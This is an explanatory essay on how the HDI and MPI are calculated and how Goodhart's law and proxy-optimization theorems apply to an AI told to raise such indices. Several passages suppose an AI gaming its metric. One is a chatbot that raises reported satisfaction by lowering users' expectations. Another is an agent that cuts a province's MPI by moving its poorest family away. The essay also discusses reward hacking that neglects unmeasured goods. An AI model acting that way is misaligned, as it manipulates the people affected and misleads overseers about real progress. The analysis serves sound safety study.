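# Goodhart's Law and Capability Indicators: What Happens When AI Is Told to Raise Measured Wellbeing

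## Capabilities, development indices and Goodhart's law

The capability approach is a framework in economics and philosophy that judges how well people live by what they are really free to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen set it out in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed her own version. Two United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) statistics apply the idea. The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person, and the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) counts the deprivations in health, education and living standards that a household suffers at the same time.

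Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. The HDI and the MPI are vulnerable to this because both stand in for a freedom that nobody observes directly. Governments have worked with such numbers for decades. An AI system instructed to improve people's lives would need them too, and it could search much harder and more widely than a ministry can for ways to improve the numbers.

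### Functioning and capability

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being nourished, being able to read, or voting. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person chooses to. In Sen's example, two people are not eating, one because she is fasting and the other because he has no food. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) explains that such people have the same functionings, since both lack nutrition, but only the person who is fasting can choose whether and how to go without food. A person's capability set is everything she could feasibly do or be. Fasting may be the only food option in one person's set and one of many in another's, as Stanton writes in *The Human Development Index* (2007), a history of the index.

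Owning a good does not guarantee that someone can benefit from it either. Stanton quotes the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns on the bicycle, which gives little mobility to someone who never learned to ride, or who lives where there are no paved roads or where custom forbids women to cycle without a male relative. Writers on capability use the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone turn a good into a functioning. The effects of public policy also depend on these conditions. Ratti and Graves imagine a law that keeps children in school until eighteen. Where neighbours disapprove of older girls studying, or where the terrain cuts a village off from the school, the law may not expand anyone's capabilities.

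Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether to specify which capabilities count. Sen declines to because he thinks a democratic process should decide. Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten, including life, bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. Anyone who builds an index has to draw up some list, even if Sen is right.

Capabilities, meaning what people could do if they chose, appeal as a standard for AI because they are harder to shrink than wants, the obvious alternative. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time often scale their wants down to what seems attainable, and a system that serves people every day can itself shape what they want. Ratti and Graves note that social media platforms have already affected how people think about personal relationships. Some proposals would write human flourishing directly into an AI system's objective.

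### What statisticians record instead

A person's capability consists largely of options they did not take. A survey can establish that a woman has no paid job, but it is much harder to find out whether she could have taken one, because the record looks the same whether she turned jobs down or nobody would have let her take them. Some researchers have written capability questionnaires that ask people directly about their options, but national statistical offices mostly record functionings, such as years of school completed, or inputs, such as income.

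How much gets lost depends on the indicator. The Cambridge University Press chapter *Augmented Human Development* treats long life and education as capabilities as well as achievements, since they amount to avoiding premature death and ignorance. This is plausible for survival, because hardly anyone chooses to die at forty, so a high rate of early death is good evidence that people lacked the means to live longer. Income, by contrast, is only an input that a person may or may not manage to turn into a fuller life.

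The same chapter still calls life expectancy and years of schooling "crude proxies", and compares them with adjusted measures. In figures pooled from four years between 1990 and 2016, life expectancy accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in healthy life expectancy, which discounts years of illness and disability. Years of schooling account for about 96 percent of the variation in quality-adjusted schooling. These very good fits come from societies where life expectancy rose in the ordinary ways, as infectious disease declined among children and treatment of heart and lung disease improved for the old.

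### The Human Development Index

UNDP introduced the HDI in its first *Human Development Report*, in 1990. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq led the project, and he wanted to replace gross national product (GNP) per person as the standard measure of a country's progress. Earlier alternatives included the Physical Quality of Life Index, published by the Overseas Development Council in 1979, which averaged infant mortality, life expectancy at age one and basic literacy.

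Sen was one of the principal consultants on the 1990 report. By Stanton's account, he did not at first see the point of a crude composite index, especially when the report would already contain so much other information. Haq answered, "We need a measure of the same level of vulgarity as GNP". He wanted a single number that left out less than GNP did. Sen's doubt fits his wider work. He had criticized utilitarians, who judge everything by the sum of satisfaction, for insisting that wellbeing must have a single measure, and he pointed out that a person can be well off without being well, or happy without having much freedom. He later praised human development as a concept and credited the reports with meeting a growing demand for plural measures, which is praise for their many tables at least as much as for the index. Haq's political argument worked, but an index that can compete with GNP has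 to be one that governments watch and try to raise, and Goodhart's law begins to apply when they do.

The calculation has two steps, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) illustrate with Benin. Each indicator first becomes an index between 0 and 1 by comparison with a fixed minimum and maximum, which UNDP calls goalposts:

index = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

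| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Benin, 2023 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Expected years of schooling, for children | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Mean years of schooling, for adults | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| National income per person (2021 dollars, adjusted for local prices) | 100 | 75,000 | 3,806 | 0.550 |

The two schooling figures average to an education index of 0.396. For income, the formula uses the natural logarithms of all three values. UNDP explains that each dimension index is a proxy for capabilities, and that an additional dollar expands a rich person's capabilities less than a poor person's. Each doubling of income adds about 0.105 to the income index, whatever the starting level, up to the ceiling of $75,000.

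The second step combines the three dimensions by a geometric mean, that is, by multiplying them and taking the cube root:

HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

For Benin this gives (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515. Until 2010 UNDP used the ordinary average, which would have given 0.525. *Augmented Human Development* explains that the change was meant to make the dimensions less substitutable and to penalize low and uneven achievement. A country with 0.6 in all three dimensions and a country with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have the same ordinary average, 0.6, but the geometric mean of the uneven country is only about 0.545. A zero in one dimension makes the whole index zero. The education index still uses the ordinary average, so an extra year of expected schooling for children can make up for a shortfall among adults.

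None of the three dimensions covers political freedom, so *Augmented Human Development* adds political and civil rights as a fourth. The HDI also uses national averages, so its value does not depend on who gets the schooling or the income. UNDP publishes a separate version that discounts each dimension for inequality, which lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437 in the technical notes.

Changes in the index are small. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a global rise of 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. It describes the 2025 rise as the slowest since the index began, excluding the pandemic years. For a country with Benin's figures, about three more months of life expectancy would raise the index by 0.001.

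### The Multidimensional Poverty Index

The MPI starts from households. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009), a working paper of the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, set out its method, and the index dates from 2010. It uses ten indicators across three dimensions, which are health, education and standard of living. Each dimension carries a third of the weight, split equally among its indicators.

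| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if… | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any child, or any adult under 70, with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no member who is old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | a school-age child is not attending, up to the age for completing class eight | 1/6 |
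| Standard of living | Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Sanitation | it has no improved toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Drinking water | it has no safe source within a 30-minute round trip on foot | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | Housing | the floor, walls or roof are of natural or rudimentary materials | 1/18 |
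| Standard of living | Assets | it has no car or truck, and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, telephone, bicycle and refrigerator | 1/18 |

For each household, the statistician adds up the weights of the indicators in which it is deprived. The total is the deprivation score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and applies to every member of the household. People with a score of one third or more count as poor. UNDP also labels people with scores from one fifth up to one third as vulnerable to poverty, and people at one half or above as severely poor.

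Alkire and Foster use a cutoff between two extremes because either extreme would misidentify who is poor. If one deprivation is enough to make someone poor, then with ten indicators most of a population may qualify, including many people whom nobody would think of as poor. If a person must be deprived in every indicator, the measure misses a destitute person who happens to be healthy. Their method therefore has one threshold within each indicator and another across all of them.

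What remains is to combine the scores into one figure for a country. The share of people who are poor is the headcount ratio, H. The average deprivation score among poor people is the intensity of poverty, A. The MPI is their product, the adjusted headcount ratio:

MPI = H × A = (sum of poor people's deprivation scores) ÷ (whole population)

UNDP works through an example with an imaginary population of twenty people in four households. The first household has four members, has lost a child and cooks with wood or a similar fuel. Its score is 1/6 + 1/18 = 0.222, so it is not poor. The other three have seven, five and four members and scores of 0.722, 0.389 and 0.500, respectively, so they are all poor. H is therefore 16/20, or 0.80, A is 0.563, and the MPI is 0.450. The first household's deprivations don't count toward the MPI because its score is below the cutoff.

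Multiplying by A makes the measure respond when poor people become less deprived, which the headcount H alone does not do. Suppose the household of seven gets electricity. Its score falls from 0.722 to 0.667, but all seven members are still poor, so H does not change. The MPI falls from 0.450 to 0.431. The textbook chapter *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* lists this sensitivity among the measure's main advantages, along with the ability to break the total down by region or indicator to see where the deprivation lies. The chapter also acknowledges that the method leaves most of the important decisions to its user: the dimensions, both kinds of cutoff, and the weights. These are value judgements, and different choices would identify different people as poor.

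Alkire and Foster suggest reading the adjusted headcount ratio as a measure of "unfreedom", in line with Sen's view of poverty as capability deprivation. This reading depends on how well the indicators reflect what people are free to do. Lacking a water source is fairly direct evidence that a family has few options. A child's absence from school is less direct evidence, because the indicator records the same value whether the school is closed, the fees are too high or the family keeps her at home. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) uses this method and finds that 1.2 billion people, 18.9 percent of the population of 108 countries, are in poverty. It reports that the number has risen for the first time since 2010.

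### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart argued that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The close fit between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy is one such regularity. Another is the finding behind two studies of basic needs from the 1980s, by Paul Streeten and Frances Stewart, that life expectancy correlates so well with other indicators that it could serve as a proxy for all basic needs. Even if that correlation was sound, a government that set out to raise only life expectancy would not necessarily have met the other needs.

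"Collapse" can mean several different things, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them. In its models, a decision-maker cannot observe the true goal G but can observe a metric M, and acts on M. In the simplest case, he accepts only those states of the world where M exceeds some threshold. The paper offers simple models and no data, so it shows how a proxy can fail but not how often proxies do. Its examples concern wind speeds and school tests; the examples below apply the same models to capabilities.

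In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. An optimizer is any person, institution or AI system that searches for actions that raise a given number. Suppose one looks for the district where girls are most free to get an education, and ranks districts by the share of girls who complete six years of school. The top district is probably a good one, but its survey probably also happened to reach better-schooled families. If the true differences and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, a district that measures twenty points above average is, in expectation, only ten points above it. Searching more districts widens the gap. Under the same assumptions, the top score among 1,000 districts overstates that district's true quality by about twice as much as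 the top score among ten. A bigger survey would reduce the sampling error, but not the difference between going to school and being free to go. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that some error of this kind is unavoidable with an inexact metric.

In **extremal** cases, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail outside it, either because the model was too simple or because different forces take over. The data linking life expectancy to healthy life expectancy cover life expectancies from about 40 to 85 years. An optimizer that raised life expectancy to 100 by keeping very frail people alive on machines would be operating outside that range, and those people might be able to do or choose very little in the added years. The original correlation would still be correct for the populations it described, none of which had been pushed that far.

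In the **causal** variant, the decision-maker intervenes on the metric, or on something between the metric and the goal, and breaks the link that made the metric informative. The MPI's assets indicator is a fair sign of a household's means because families ordinarily buy radios and bicycles when they have money to spare. If a ministry gave every poor household one of each, those households would no longer count as deprived in assets, but their incomes would not change. The gifts would have some value in themselves, but Robeyns's point about bicycles still applies. In a village without usable roads, or where women may not ride alone, a household could meet the assets threshold without its members being able to travel any further than before.

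In the **adversarial** case, other people with their own goals react to the metric. If a ministry pays schools according to attendance, a head teacher who needs the money can mark absent children as present, and the largest recorded gains can then come from the schools that falsify their registers most. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The same problem can arise without a bounty if someone knows which metric the decision-maker will use and can manipulate it for their own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant link this case to Campbell's law, which holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

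The four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, and all of them depend on optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely an optimizer searches for ways to raise its target. For this reason, Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially serious for AI.

### How an AI system could come to pursue such numbers

Goodhart's law can matter even when no AI is told to raise the HDI. A company might train a consumer chatbot on wellbeing signals, for example by asking users every week how satisfied they are with their lives and reinforcing whatever behaviour preceded higher answers. The chatbot can influence those answers because it talks to the same users all day. Users might report more satisfaction because they have more options, or because the conversations have gradually lowered their expectations, and training would reinforce the chatbot's behaviour in both cases. The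 second case is the old problem of adaptive preferences, except that training now rewards the chatbot for causing the adaptation.

Software that allocates public money is a more limited optimizer. It might rank households by deprivation score and send cash to those at the top. Because it only picks from a list, and doesn't build clinics or change what people want, its typical errors are regressional and adversarial. Some households rank high because of mistakes in the data, and applicants and local officials learn what the formula counts. People have dealt with both problems for as long as means tests have existed, but software applies the formula on a larger scale and keeps it the same long enough for people to study it.

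An AI agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out actions on its own, might receive a budget and the instruction to lower a province's MPI. It could look for any action that lowers the number, including actions the index's designers never considered, instead of choosing from a list someone else had drawn up. The causal and extremal variants therefore become the main worry. In UNDP's imaginary population, if the agent persuades the household of seven, the poorest of the four, to move across the provincial border, the province's MPI falls from 0.450 to about 0.303, but none of the thirteen people who stay is any better off.

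## What happens to things the index leaves out

Moving a poor family out of a province lowers the province's MPI without taking anything from the people who stay. Most ways of improving an index, however, take money, land or working hours away from another purpose. If the index does not cover that purpose, the loss never appears in the score. AI researchers have worked out how large such hidden losses can become when a machine pursues an incomplete goal, and some economists have asked what a government would do if it tried to maximize the HDI.

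### The omitted-attribute theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a human who can change the world only through a robot. They describe the world as a list of attributes. The human values all of them, so true value rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes draw on shared resources, and beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower limit.

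The human cannot list every attribute that matters, so the robot receives a proxy, a score that depends on some of the attributes and ignores the rest. This score is the robot's only link to what the human wants. The robot changes the world in small steps, within the available resources, until the score is as high as it can get.

If the proxy rises with every attribute it counts, and this process converges to a final state, then every uncounted attribute is at its minimum in that state (Theorem 1).

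The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot had settled on a state in which some uncounted attribute, say free time, was still above its minimum. The robot could lower free time slightly and use the resources this released to raise an attribute that the index counts. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the robot would not have stopped at the old one. This argument does not require the robot to be hostile to free time, and it holds for any method of search.

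To see how the losses build up, suppose people value health, schooling, housing and free time. The true value of a state is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. The proxy is the same sum without free time. The amounts can total at most 40, and none can fall below 0.1. At the start, 15 of the 40 units are unused.

| Stage | Health, schooling and housing (each) | Free time | Proxy score | True value |
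|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 10 | 4.83 | 7.13 |
| No idle resources left | 10 | 10 | 6.91 | 9.21 |
| Half the free time gone | 11.7 | 5 | 7.37 | 8.98 |
| Nine tenths gone | 13 | 1 | 7.69 | 7.69 |
| Final state | 13.3 | 0.1 | 7.76 | 5.46 |

At first the optimizer puts idle resources to use, and true value rises along with the score. The second row happens to be the best state these resources allow. After that, the optimizer raises the score only by cutting free time. The last step adds 0.07 to the score and takes 2.23 from true value, but anyone who watched only the score would have seen steady progress. The table assumes that the optimizer uses idle resources first, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't guarantee. An optimizer that started by cutting free time would reach the same final state without passing through the better states in between.

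The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers choose a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises briefly, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of these attributes.

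### How bad the final state is

Theorem 1 does not by itself imply harm, since an attribute's minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when the harm has no limit. It requires that, for every level u, the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and worth at least u to the human is compact. Here, compact means roughly that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops below u. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, full optimization ends at or below u, provided that the minimum of some uncounted attribute is low enough. The main part of one sufficient condition for compactness is that every attribute has diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses.

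The outcome depends heavily on the minimum. In the example above, a minimum of 0.001 for free time would bring true value down to 0.86. With a minimum of 1, true value would stop at 7.69, which is higher than where it started.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises two objections to the theorem as an explanation of why proxies fail. One is that the theorem shows pursuing a proxy would be bad if the minimums were low, but they might not be. In Neth's example, two attributes have a minimum of zero and an optimizer maximizes only one of them. Total value ends at about 4.25 regardless of where it starts, which is a slight improvement if it starts at 4 and a clear loss if it starts at 6. By the same logic, pursuing only schooling and survival could help a very poor country but harm a richer one.

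The other objection is that compactness excludes any value function with a floor. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, the theorem does not apply, even though an optimizer can still ruin something that matters. Neth suggests asking first whether the best feasible states keep some of the uncounted attributes above their minimums. If they do, fully optimizing the proxy misses those states. This conclusion is weaker than unlimited harm, but it relies on much less.

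### A planner who maximizes the HDI

People have already treated the HDI as a target. In 2005 India's president, Abdul Kalam, urged Indians to work together to raise the country from 127th place in the HDI ranking to 20th. Engineer, King and Roy (2005), in *The human development index as a criterion for optimal planning*, worked out which economic plan would maximize the index.

Their planner runs a closed economy for a single period and chooses how much to spend on education (E), on health (H) and on consumption per person (c), which covers everything else people use. Spending on education and health determines schooling and life expectancy. These in turn determine output per person (y), because educated people produce more and longer lives enlarge the workforce. Output has to pay for everything:

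life expectancy × c + E + H ≤ y

Engineer and colleagues set a floor on consumption per person at the level beyond which more consumption no longer improves schooling or survival. They cite some support for such a level from Sudhir Anand and Martin Ravallion, who found that average consumption in 22 developing countries did not affect life expectancy once they allowed for health spending and the extent of extreme poverty.

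The planner maximizes the HDI as UNDP then calculated it, a weighted sum of the three component indexes. Engineer and colleagues prove that the best plan always sets consumption exactly at the floor. Consumption uses up resources but neither counts in the index nor affects output. If people consumed more than the floor, the planner could get a higher score by moving the excess to schools or clinics. The argument is the same as the proof of Theorem 1, with consumption as the uncounted attribute.

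The HDI's income component does not protect consumption, because it measures what the economy produces, regardless of who spends it or on what. Suppose output is $10,000 per person and the planner moves $1,000 of it from household budgets to hospitals. With UNDP's current goalposts, the income index stays at 0.696 because output has not fallen, while the health index rises. Engineer and colleagues show that the weight on income makes no difference to the plan unless schooling and health affect output. If they do, the weight affects only how the planner divides money between education and health.

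Consumption is still sacrificed under the geometric mean that UNDP adopted in 2010, because the proof requires only that the index rise with education and health.

The plan is also egalitarian, although nothing in the index penalizes inequality. If the floor is the same for everyone, everyone consumes the same amount. Spending on schools and clinics has diminishing returns for each person, so when people are alike the planner spreads it evenly too. Engineer and colleagues regard this as a point in the HDI's favour, since critics had wanted a penalty for inequality in the formula. But the equality is grim, because nobody consumes more than the minimum. Equal consumption also doesn't give people equal capability, because a disabled person may need to consume more than her neighbour to be able to do the same things.

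The model leaves out capital, economic growth and incentives. People who can keep only a minimum of what they produce may well work less, which would force the planner to let them keep more. *Maximizing human development* (Engineer and King, 2013) later dealt with growth. In a standard growth model, maximizing the HDI still pushes consumption to minimal levels. The economy also builds up more education or health capital than it would under the "golden rule", the level of investment that gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain.

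Engineer, King and Roy (2008) propose two repairs in the working-paper version of *The Human Development Index as a Criterion for Optimal Planning*. The simpler one is to drop income from the index, because in the best plan it only distorts the choice between health and education. The other is to replace income with net income, meaning income minus spending on education and health. When all output is spent, the budget constraint above makes net income equal to consumption, so this change adds the missing attribute to the index. The best plan then balances consumption, education and health. In the journal version, also from 2008, they offer the same remedy and find that UNDP's gender-related development index leads to similar plans.

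The repaired index would still leave out other things, such as free time. The 2005 model fixes the total amount of labour, so its planner cannot lengthen the working day. A planner who could lengthen it would have reason to, as long as longer hours produced more output and did not damage health or schooling too much. The planner would then be giving up free time to raise the index, as it gave up consumption before the repair.

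### Counting every attribute, but at the wrong rates

Adding every missing attribute to the index might still not be enough, as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do.

Fully optimizing a complete proxy is guaranteed only to end in an efficient state, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Such a state can still be terrible. The paper's Theorem 6.1, which assumes that the attributes have bounded ranges, states that people value some efficient state at or below a given level if and only if pursuing some complete proxy leads to a state they value at or below that level. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its proxy includes both the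 number of meals and customer satisfaction, but under one possible weighting the agent serves as many meals as it can and gives up on satisfaction altogether.

In the earlier example, giving free time a weight of 0.01 in the proxy, against 1 for each of the others, leaves free time at about 0.13 when the optimizer finishes. True value is 5.74, hardly better than the 5.46 from leaving free time out. A complete proxy can even do worse than an incomplete one, because it can select the efficient state with 39.7 units of health and 0.1 of everything else, which has a true value of about −3.2.

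Cross and colleagues also prove a theorem about testing. Suppose developers compare a proxy with human values across many possible states and accept it if large disagreements are rare enough. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible state. Such a proxy nearly matches human values almost everywhere but gives its top score in a tiny region around the worst state. A 99 percent correlation between an indicator and a better measure can therefore be misleading, because the cases where they disagree may be the ones that optimization leads to.

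Both theorems prove only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one, and that the proxy with the tiny region is not a natural one.

### How much information a safe score would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much information a designer must supply when an objective scores only outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. Instructions to raise the HDI or lower the MPI are objectives of this kind. They call performance catastrophic when its value falls below a chosen safety threshold, which is no higher than what an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about the world or human preferences. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, while a very capable agent pursuing an arbitrary score is much more dangerous because it can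 make large changes to the world.

Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information about people's real preferences that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome it aims for. D measures how far the safety threshold is from what optimizing an arbitrary score would yield, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. With a threshold of 0.5 and a yield of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least half a terabyte. The HDI's entire formula, including its goalposts, takes a few lines of text. D is divided by p because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the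 designer has to identify a great many acceptable ones in advance.

The crucial assumption is that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of any other. People's judgements about welfare don't work that way, since anyone who knows that one famine is bad can infer that the next will be too. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped by value and the groups are independent of one another. In this version, p is the probability of reaching a group. They argue that p would often still be tiny, but that depends on how broad the groups are. If a capable agent could almost always reach some broad group, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to D alone, which is 4 bits in the example. The theorem is therefore alarming to the extent that good and bad futures differ in fine detail, which it assumes but cannot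 show.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can supply, some proxy combined with some level of optimization pressure does better than an agent with no information. The main condition is that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out not to be. In their formula, a penalty keeps the agent close to its uninformed starting behaviour, and weakening the penalty raises the pressure. The earlier table shows the same pattern. An optimizer only strong enough to reach the second row would have achieved the best possible result with a proxy that ignores free time. The theorem doesn't identify the right level of pressure.

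### Errors with heavy tails

So far the proxy has left something out or weighted it badly. It can also contain error, and then the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not negligible. Bell curves have light tails, which is why the district ranked first by a noisy schooling survey was still a good one, although its score exaggerated its quality.

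A single large mistake can change this. Suppose that true quality and ordinary survey error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of ten points. The top scorer among ten districts is then, on average, about 11 points better than the typical district, and the top scorer among 1,000 is about 23 points better. If a misplaced digit adds 100 points to the score of one of the 1,000 districts, that district will almost certainly come first, but its expected quality is only average. An official who looked at only ten districts would probably have chosen a better one.

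*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes recent mathematical work that generalizes the point. The effect of harder optimization depends on whether the gap between the proxy and the goal has a heavier tail than the goal itself. When the goal has the heavier tail, harder optimization continues to help. As the tail of the gap gets heavier, optimization first becomes useless, because very high scores no longer indicate a better result. It can then become harmful, and further gains in the score come with losses in the goal, in some cases without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.

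Maier and colleagues add that developers cannot tell in advance which case they are in, because that would require a formula for the goal itself. They treat the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the gap between proxy and goal can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. Not knowing how the tails behave is a good reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that the harmful case is the usual one.

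### When a partial index is safe to pursue

Theorem 1 assumes the optimizer can turn an uncounted attribute into a counted one. But if children learn little when hungry, an agent maximizing schooling has to keep them fed even if its proxy ignores food. Suppose that in the earlier example none of the three counted attributes can exceed twice the uncounted one. An optimizer with the same proxy then stops at about 11.4 for each counted attribute and 5.7 for the uncounted one. The true value is 9.05, close to the best possible 9.21.

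An uncounted attribute is protected only to the extent that the counted ones depend on it. If the counted attributes can be up to 100 times the uncounted one, the uncounted one ends at 0.13. Engineer and colleagues found something similar when they considered removing the floor on consumption and letting consumption affect schooling and survival directly. Their planner would then cut consumption below the old floor and stop only where further cuts would lower the index. An uncounted attribute that helps produce counted ones is kept in the quantity that production requires, which may be less than people want for themselves.

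Leaving things out of the index does more harm when they are complements in what people value, as opposed to complements in production. If a life is only as good as its worst part, so that true value is the smallest of the four amounts, the final state in the table is worth 0.1 and the starting state 5. Leaving something out is safer when it is a substitute for what the index counts. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes take the same resources per unit but one is worth twice as much, and a proxy that counts only the more valuable one peaks exactly where true value does. An index of electric lighting that ignored kerosene lamps might come close to this, since few people would miss the lamps once they had reliable electricity.

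Satiation can also either limit or worsen the loss of attributes the index leaves out. If the score stops rising once health, schooling and housing each reach 10, the optimizer in the example has no reason to take the remaining free time. The MPI has such a ceiling because it cannot fall below zero, so an agent gains nothing more once it has lifted every household out of measured poverty. A ceiling removes the motive for taking more from the uncounted attributes but does not restore what the agent has already taken. Satiation in people's needs makes the loss worse. If a fifteenth year of school adds nothing to someone's life but still adds to the score, the optimizer will give up things that person values to provide it.

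A weak optimizer may stop before it does damage, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this is not guaranteed. A careless robot could wreck an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain in the score, and in the worst case the human's only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices uncounted attributes only when the resources go into counted ones. With such a robot, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements as long as the proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resources. In the example this is true at the start, when a little more health is worth twice as much as a little more free time. In the second row, all four attributes are worth the same at the margin. After that, free time is worth the most, so the proxy covers the wrong attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep updating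 the proxy as the most valuable attributes change.

The optimizer might also give some weight to the true goal. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. In the adapted model, an AI agent gives some weight to its evaluation and the rest to what its designer wants. The agent always puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, but not necessarily none. If the optimizer in the example gave a tenth of its weight to true value and the rest to the proxy, free time would end at 1.29 instead of 0.1, and true value would end at 7.93, above the 7.13 at the start. With only a hundredth of the weight on true value, true value would end at 5.74.

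Wang and Huang expect the neglect to get worse as agents acquire more tools. Every tool adds something to evaluate, and so does every pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools create 55 things to evaluate and a hundred create 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share that anyone checks falls towards zero. This argument depends mostly on the assumption that a fixed fraction of pairs will always interact, so it wouldn't apply to a set of tools with few interactions. An agent with a provincial budget would face many interactions, since changes to roads, clinics, food prices and working hours all affect one another.

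## What weights and poverty cutoffs reward

The losses described so far fell mostly on things that an index leaves out. The formula also affects how an optimizer treats the things the index counts, because it determines how much of one makes up for a loss of another and whose gains count most. The most disputed trade-off in the HDI is between years of life and income, while the main problem in the MPI is the cutoff that separates poor people from everyone else.

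### What a year of life is worth in the HDI

An index that combines life expectancy with income implicitly puts a price on a year of life expectancy. The price is the extra income per person that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. It equals the amount one more year adds to the index divided by the amount one more dollar of income per person adds.

Under the ordinary average that UNDP used until 2010, and with today's goalposts, which are 65 years apart for life expectancy, an extra year would add 1/3 × 1/65 to the index, or about 0.005, in any country. An extra dollar would add 1 ÷ (3 × 6.62 × income), where 6.62 is the natural logarithm of the maximum income divided by the minimum. The price of a year is therefore

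ordinary average: income × 6.62 ÷ 65

This is about 10 percent of average income in every country. Under the geometric mean, what each dimension adds depends on how far the country already is above the minimum, and the price becomes

geometric mean: income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

The second price equals the first multiplied by the income index and divided by the health index. Switching to the geometric mean therefore lowered the implied price of life in countries whose income index was below their health index, and the percentage drop was largest where the income index was lowest relative to the health index.

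| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Price of a year, ordinary average | Price of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary poor country | $800 | 60 | $81 | $42 |
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $339 |
| Imaginary rich country | $50,000 | 82 | $5,092 | $5,012 |

These prices apply to small changes. Making up for the loss of a full year takes slightly more, about $364 in Benin.

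*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) calculated the dollar value of a year of life in the first HDI that used the geometric mean. A year was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, $5.51 in Liberia, the next lowest, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. Switching to the geometric mean had lowered the value in all but eight of 169 countries. A policy that shortened lives in Zimbabwe by a year and raised income by 52 cents per person would have raised the country's HDI.

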